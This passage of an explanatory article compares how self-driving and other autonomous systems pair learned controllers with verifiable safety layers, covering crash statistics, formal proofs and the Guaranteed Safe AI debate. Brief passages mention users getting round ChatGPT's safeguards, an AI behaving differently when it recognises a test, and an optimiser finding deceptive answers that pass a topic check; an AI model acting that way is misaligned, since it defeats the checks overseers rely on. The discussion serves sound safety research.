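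This description fits two very different designs. In one, the layer uses neural networks only to identify which rule applies, for example by recognising a police officer, and then compares the path with a fixed limit. Engineers could prove that comparison correct. In the other, a neural network classifies the path as safe or dangerous, so the backstop could be as hard to verify as the controller it checks.

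The layer is also only partly independent of the decoder, which generates both the paths and signals for checking them. If the decoder mistook a stationary lorry for an overhead sign, it might propose a path through the lorry and also give the layer faulty signals for checking that path. However, Waymo's model outputs explicit objects and road features, so the layer has positions to check.

The layer had final authority on traffic law but could still fail. Waymo (2025) says that its cars never rely solely on remote assistants, yet in January 2026 one of its cars passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

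Waymo regards a separate check as essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates. He gave no test results. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with Waymo's head start.

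### NVIDIA's two parallel systems

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model does the core driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and adds safety limits. A classical stack is conventional driving software with separate stages for perception, planning and control.

Two systems running in parallel can produce different paths. Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said the car picks the safest and most comfortable one, usually the end-to-end model's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).

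Software that weighs safety against comfort might choose the smoother of two paths even though it is slightly riskier. Comfort can't affect the result in a Simplex decision module. NVIDIA may rule out dangerous paths before weighing safety against comfort, since it says the car stays within defined safety parameters, but its announcement doesn't list those parameters.

The CLA's system is *Level 2* on the industry's scale of automation, so a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a larger Mercedes that also runs both systems in parallel but is designed for *Level 4*, at which the car drives itself under certain conditions without supervision. NVIDIA plans to offer rides in it through Uber. With no driver to take over, the software that chooses between the two paths will matter much more.

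### Mobileye's explicit rules

Mobileye splits the learned part of its driving system among several models. The Guardian in its Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme checks the resulting path, and the car also applies the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules explicitly.

Mobileye has published its safety rules in far more detail than the other companies. The RSS formulas and their proof are public, which is how outside researchers found the missing condition in the following-distance result. The proof covers only the formulas, and Mobileye does not appear to have published a proof that the software in its cars calculates them correctly.

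In a 2024 talk, the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, gave several reasons for not relying on one end-to-end network. Mobileye summarises them:

- Language models were unreliable at long calculations until developers let them use a calculator. A car similarly has little reason to learn a stopping distance from examples when a short program can calculate it.
- A network that imitates people may learn common mistakes. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, and the data alone do not mark this as wrong.
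- Rare dangers appear too seldom in the data, however much a company collects.

Mobileye also argued that an end-to-end system might run for a few hours between failures, orders of magnitude less than needed, and that each tenfold improvement is harder than the last. It estimated from a live demonstration by Elon Musk that Tesla's system failed about once an hour. One demonstration of an earlier version is very little evidence about Tesla's current software.

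### The case for end-to-end learning

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, rely much more on a single network. One of their main arguments is that dividing the software into stages loses information. Perception might pass the planner a summary such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking at 1 m/s", which leaves out that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Guan and colleagues add that engineers often tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good driving. If developers train the whole network together, they can use a driving mistake to correct every stage, including what perception passes on.

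Another argument is that hand-written rules are brittle. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, wrote in 2025 that human values are extremely difficult to codify and easier to learn from data, in a post reproduced by the blog qwagrox. One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is deciding whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. The same decision arose with the broken-down van, where the outcome depended on how developers ranked the rules. A network can learn from the many people who have made that decision well, but it can also learn people's bad driving habits, as Mobileye's example of stop signs shows.

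End-to-end systems can also adapt quickly to new places. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that journalists rode in a Nissan using Wayve's software in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. He also says that the network learned to edge forward at blind turnings until it had a clear view, whereas under RSS engineers must first choose what speed to assume for hidden traffic. These examples don't show how often the network makes mistakes.

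Kendall thinks companies that combine end-to-end learning with hand-written rules often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity. The experiments described earlier give this view some support, since safety filters sometimes slowed a car too much or kept a robot from finishing its task. But the filters also prevented collisions.

Most arguments for end-to-end learning concern how a car should drive, so a company can accept them and still add a short safety check. Calculating a stopping distance doesn't require codifying human values, apart from choosing a few numbers such as the hardest braking to expect. Waymo combines the two approaches. It trains its foundation model end to end and prefers a few large models partly because they learn what is relevant from data instead of from "brittle human priors". Guan and colleagues found that many systems called end-to-end also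 contain structured descriptions of the road and safety filters.

Wayve's Kendall says that developers can't count on more data to remove a network's errors, and that the design must also handle faults safely. Wayve and the chip maker Qualcomm sell Wayve's network together with active safety systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles*. Such systems typically include automatic emergency braking. It is unclear whether the network or the safety systems take priority when they disagree. Tesla's public arguments for end-to-end learning also don't make clear whether a separate check can override the network.

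This will matter more when these systems drive without supervision. In June 2026, Wayve announced that Stellantis robotaxis using its system would join Uber's network, according to Shirouzu of Reuters. Wayve has also worked on a framework for testing driving datasets, described in the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Such tests can show whether the data cover conditions such as heavy rain at night, but not how the network will drive in those conditions.

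| Company | Neural networks handle | Fixed rules cover | Last word | Published formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Perception, prediction, paths and part of the check | Physical limits and traffic law | Validation layer | None known |
| NVIDIA (in the CLA) | Core driving | Limits in the classical stack | Human driver | None known |
| Mobileye | Several separate models | RSS | Guardian and RSS checks | RSS formulas, but not the car's software |
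| Wayve | Everything from sensors to motion | Active safety systems in some products | Unclear without a driver | None known |
| Tesla | Everything from sensors to controls | Unclear | Human driver, when there is one | None known |

### Checked, certified or proved

Companies often use similar words for different kinds of evidence. In its 2025 description of its AI, Waymo sets out an approach in which "safety is proven, not just promised". Here, "proven" refers to evidence from simulation, testing and driving, not a mathematical proof.

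Suppose a company requires its car to brake at 5 m/s² once a stationary obstacle is 40 metres away. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops just in time. At 25 m/s it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

Software that enforces this rule is called a *rule-based check*. It is easy to read and does the same thing every time, but the rule is wrong.

A *certified development process* is evidence about how engineers work. Auditors could confirm that the team documented the 40-metre rule, reviewed the code and ran its planned tests. But if all the tests were run at 20 m/s or less, everyone could follow the process correctly and still miss the mistake.

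An engineer trying to write a *formal proof* that the car never hits the obstacle at any speed up to 30 m/s would fail, because the claim is false. The step where the proof failed would show that the distance has to depend on the speed.

Certification can cover problems that such a proof leaves out. ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a computer failing while the car is braking. According to NVIDIA, a supervised car must detect the failure and return control to the driver, while an unsupervised one must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a perception system that works as designed but misses a pedestrian. ISO 21448 is more likely than ISO 26262 to expose the 40-metre rule. However, it requires engineers to show that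 no unreasonable risk remains, which is weaker than proving that a collision can't happen.

Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, lists the main certificates and assessments behind the system in the CLA:

- NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ISO 26262 at its strictest level.
- The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process.
- Another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics.

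The operating-system result supports one part of the Simplex argument, that a fault in the driving controller must not disable the safety layer. None of the three proves that the classical stack's rules prevent collisions. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* advertises certified development processes and "independent safety checks", but a certificate for the process does not prove that the checks are correct.

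The CLA also had the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessor, tested in 2025. That score covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash.

TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case programme. Waymo says that the auditors reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme follows industry guidance and an international standard. The audit therefore supports Waymo's method of arguing that its cars are safe, but it doesn't independently establish that they are safe.

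### Waymo's crash record

The strongest public evidence about any of these systems comes from crash records. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
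| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

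The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Human-driven cars are also older on average. To allow for this, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

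The figure for serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. At the average US rate, human driving over the same distance would lead to about three deaths.

A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four cities between 2021 and 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

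Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as scraping the underside of a car on a driveway, while human drivers usually report only injuries or significant damage. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the robotaxi crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%, even if the researchers classified every crash correctly. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

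The institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies selected crashes differently, although both depend on Waymo's mileage data.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its own figures count injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the robotaxi is occupied, fell by about as much as injuries.

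### Which part prevents the crashes

A following-distance rule should most directly prevent rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, which suggests that needless braking was not causing many crashes.

A working safety layer would explain the 91%, but so would a driving controller that monitors the road constantly and keeps a sensible gap. According to Waymo, even ordinary automatic emergency braking prevents about half of such crashes.

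Two very different systems could have the same crash rate. Suppose one company's driving controller would cause 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on its own, and its safety layer prevents almost none of them. Another company's controller would cause 7, and its safety layer prevents nine-tenths of them. Both fleets would have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, but removing the safety layer would barely change the first fleet's rate and would raise the second's tenfold.

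Waymo's cars also have several types of sensor, detailed maps and remote assistants, and they are designed to obey speed limits. Any of these could account for part of the reduction in crashes. Most of Waymo's crash figures combine every software release, so they can't show how the crash rate changed when Waymo altered one part.

Measuring the safety layer's contribution would require comparing the same car with and without it. A company could not responsibly do this on public roads, but it could replay the layer's interventions in simulation and count how many would have ended in a crash without the layer. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers reacted. Counting interventions alone would not be enough, because some would have been unnecessary.

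Comparing companies' crash rates cannot yet show whether the way a company checks its network's driving affects safety. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Even if Tesla published its mileage, its cars rely on cameras alone, so a difference from Waymo might come from the sensors instead of the checks.

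## When the same division works outside driving

The induction behind the motorway proof doesn't depend on the machine being a car. It works for any optimised controller with a separate safety layer, as long as five premises are true:

1. Engineers can define the harm using quantities that the system measures.
2. They can put a limit on how much the situation could worsen between checks.
3. A safe fallback is always within reach.
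4. The safety layer sees every action that could cause the harm and can stop it.
5. Each check finishes before the action takes effect.

Take a chemical reactor that explodes at 200 °C. An optimised controller adjusts the heating and the flow of ingredients to make as much product as possible, and the fallback is to flood the reactor with coolant. Suppose the reactor warms by at most 2 °C per second, the safety layer checks it every 5 seconds, and the coolant takes 10 seconds to work. The temperature could rise by 30 °C in those 15 seconds, so the layer has to release the coolant at 170 °C.

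This guarantee no longer holds if any one of its premises is false. If the danger is a toxic by-product that no sensor detects, the layer has nothing to compare with a limit. If nobody knows how fast the reaction can heat up, no trigger temperature is certain to be low enough. If the coolant pump has no power, detecting the danger in time doesn't help. If workers can add ingredients through a hatch that the layer doesn't control, the reactor may warm faster than the calculation allows. If a check takes a minute, the temperature could rise by 120 °C before the layer responds.

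### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so they are a harder test of the third premise than cars. Like its predecessor TCAS, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system ACAS X tells pilots when to climb or descend. It chooses among 16 instructions, called advisories, using a large table of scores. Computers optimised the table in advance, with heavy penalties for near-collisions and small ones for disturbing the pilot.

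The table corresponds to the driving controller, and it is too big to verify directly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the number of cases at half a trillion or more. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near-collision. A near-collision occurs when another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

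The researchers proved the safe regions correct and compared them with the table. Parts of the table were provably safe, but in some situations a pilot who followed its advice could still have a near-collision. The researchers therefore used the small formal part to find mistakes in the optimised part without analysing how the scores arose.

The proofs depend on how the pilot responds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, closing at 250 m/s, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. ACAS X assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates upwards with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A pilot who only just meets these assumptions gains 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the advisory, so it has to come when the aircraft are at least 2.8 kilometres apart. If the pilot takes ten seconds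 to respond to an advisory at that distance, the aircraft will have climbed only about one foot when the other one arrives.

The second premise also needs a limit on the other aircraft. The early proofs assumed it flew in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer replaced this assumption with a game between two pilots who decide independently and may get in each other's way, and proved conditions under which the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision. They still had to limit how quickly the other aircraft can change its vertical speed, because no strategy works against an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

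ACAS X does not satisfy the fourth premise because it advises the pilot but doesn't fly the aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, even though TCAS had issued instructions in both cockpits.

### NASA's proofs for uncrewed aircraft

Without a pilot on board, the safety layer can take control itself. NASA researchers have proved the Simplex argument in a theorem prover in a general form that engineers can adapt to different machines. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, reduce the safety of the whole system to three statements:

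- At the start, the machine is safe, and either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition is true.
- While the untrusted controller is running, the machine stays safe, and if the monitor's condition becomes false, the handover condition is true.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

The untrusted controller can be a black box, apart from limits such as a maximum speed. In one braking example, the researchers found during the proof that they had to limit the time between checks.

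*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* applies the method to three tasks. In one, a fixed-wing aircraft has to stay inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller may fly it anywhere within an inner circle. If a check finds the aircraft outside the inner circle, the fallback turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight back.

Suppose the aircraft flies at up to 20 m/s in each of two directions (28 m/s diagonally), turns at 0.2 radians per second and is checked every second. It could overshoot the inner circle by 28 metres before the next check, and its turning circle is up to 283 metres across, so a surrounding ring 311 metres wide is enough. The inner circle also needs a radius of more than 400 metres, because otherwise the aircraft might circle the centre without ever facing it.

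The equations don't include wind. A steady wind of 5 m/s would carry the aircraft 157 metres, half the width of the ring, during one full turn.

In another task, one aircraft follows another. Suppose both fly at 10 to 20 m/s, the follower can slow down at 2 m/s², and checks are one second apart. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before the next check and by another 25 metres while the follower slows down. The follower therefore needs 35 metres on top of the required spacing. The formula printed in the paper gives only 24 metres, and its result gets smaller as the checks become less frequent, which can't be right.

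The theorem prover checked a computer file rather than the printed page, so the mistake may exist only in print. But an engineer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe monitor. A person has to compare the proved statement with the real task, because a theorem prover can't. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

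Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue for extending this approach to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

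In the motorway example, the world model consists of the cars' equations of motion and their braking limits. One of the paper's own examples is a self-driving car that follows a full rulebook in planned scenarios and a smaller core specification elsewhere.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss a dangerous input. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

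They do not require a perfect world model. The model can allow for a whole set of things that people might do without predicting which one they will do, much as RSS allows for any braking up to a limit. It can also include a probability of being wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

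The guaranteed probability of meeting the specification falls quickly for a system that acts often. With ten steps a second and an error probability of one in a million per step, the chance that the system violates the specification could be as high as 3.5% after an hour and 58% after a day.

### Harms without a compact definition

The rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify than the rule that a car must never hit the one in front. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Engineers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, such as a list of forbidden topics. But strong optimisation tends to make such a measure a poor guide to harm, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

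Heavy optimisation can be combined safely with a small guarantee if the guarantee rules out the harm itself. A correct control envelope does this for driving, since the car never hits the one ahead even if the controller spends all its time at the edge of the envelope. Forbidding certain topics does not rule out deception, so an AI that searches for the most persuasive answer avoiding those topics may find one that passes the check and still deceives the reader.

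Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that most of the AI threats people worry about are too complex to model. For example, even the definition of misinformation is unclear, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. A chatbot's developer also doesn't know who will see its answers, and so doesn't know whose minds to model. Dickson compares the proposal with the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software, although software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

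In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks large neural networks have far too many weights to verify.

### Replies to the critics

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proofs would concern the world model and the AI's outputs, so nobody has to verify the weights. The world model must be correct but need not be exact. For example, it might establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If measurements contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a backup controller, as in Simplex. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world,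 and that this one at least makes them explicit.

These replies are convincing when physics limits how a machine can move. They help much less with persuasion, because nobody knows of a comparable limit on how people react to a text. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would include harmful reactions to almost any answer, so the only provably safe chatbot would be one that never answers. Ammann accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. It is better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

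The two sides also disagree about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who had proposed verified synthesis machines with Max Tegmark, replied beneath Ammann's article that the machine would only have to check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. It would be simple to prove that a machine follows this rule, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

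Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, just as a cautious safety layer in a car blocks some safe manoeuvres.

| System | Harm measurable | Effects limited | Fallback within reach | Layer can stop every action | Check fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Yes | If the other aircraft keeps within limits | Yes, if the warning is early | No, the pilot decides | Yes |
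| Uncrewed aircraft in a fixed airspace | Yes | Yes, without wind | Yes, turning back | Yes | Yes, at the required rate |
| DNA machine with an approved list | Only as "not on the list" | Only if the list is right | Yes, refusing | If nobody can bypass it | Yes |
| General chatbot | No | No | Usually, refusing | Only if it has no other way to act | No adequate check exists |

### The UK's change of plan

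Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. The largest test of the agenda may be Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

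ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. David Dalrymple, its director at the time, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. His successor, Ammann, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and verification. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

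The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Software suits the five premises better than conversation does, because a program's instructions have exact meanings and a firewall can inspect every message passing through it. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

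The UK programme runs until the end of 2027. Success with a firewall would show that AI can help build verified software, but would not show that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose AI.

### What cheaper proofs change

In November 2026 the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines, according to the community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ammann's reply to the critics had cited much more modest progress, a rise in AI systems' success rate from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems. Finding a proof is therefore a much weaker obstacle than it was then.

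If proofs took less work, engineers could prove rules for many more traffic scenarios, and for thousands of combinations of speed, slope and grip. A company like Mobileye could try to prove that the software in its cars calculates the RSS distances correctly, as well as proving the formulas. Engineers could also update proofs more easily when a design changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes a method for doing this and uses it to extend the ACAS X safety proof to a different formula for the safe region.

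A controller could attach a proof to each plan. Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper that lets a plan take effect only after checking its proof, since checking a proof is much quicker than finding one.

However, mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, whereas for a car or an aircraft, the right statement to prove is often unclear. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still need to examine. A proof of the wrong statement could also create false confidence.

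Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proving than with specifying and modelling, but Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two proposed specifications give different answers. At the junction described earlier, people would still have to choose a limit on how hard drivers with priority should ever have to brake, but AI could point out that a 60-metre gap is too short if the limit is 2 m/s² and long enough if it is 4 m/s².

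Developers also need to check their assumptions about the world against measurements. Even if proofs become easy to produce, they will still need road data on how often drivers brake harder than the assumed limit.
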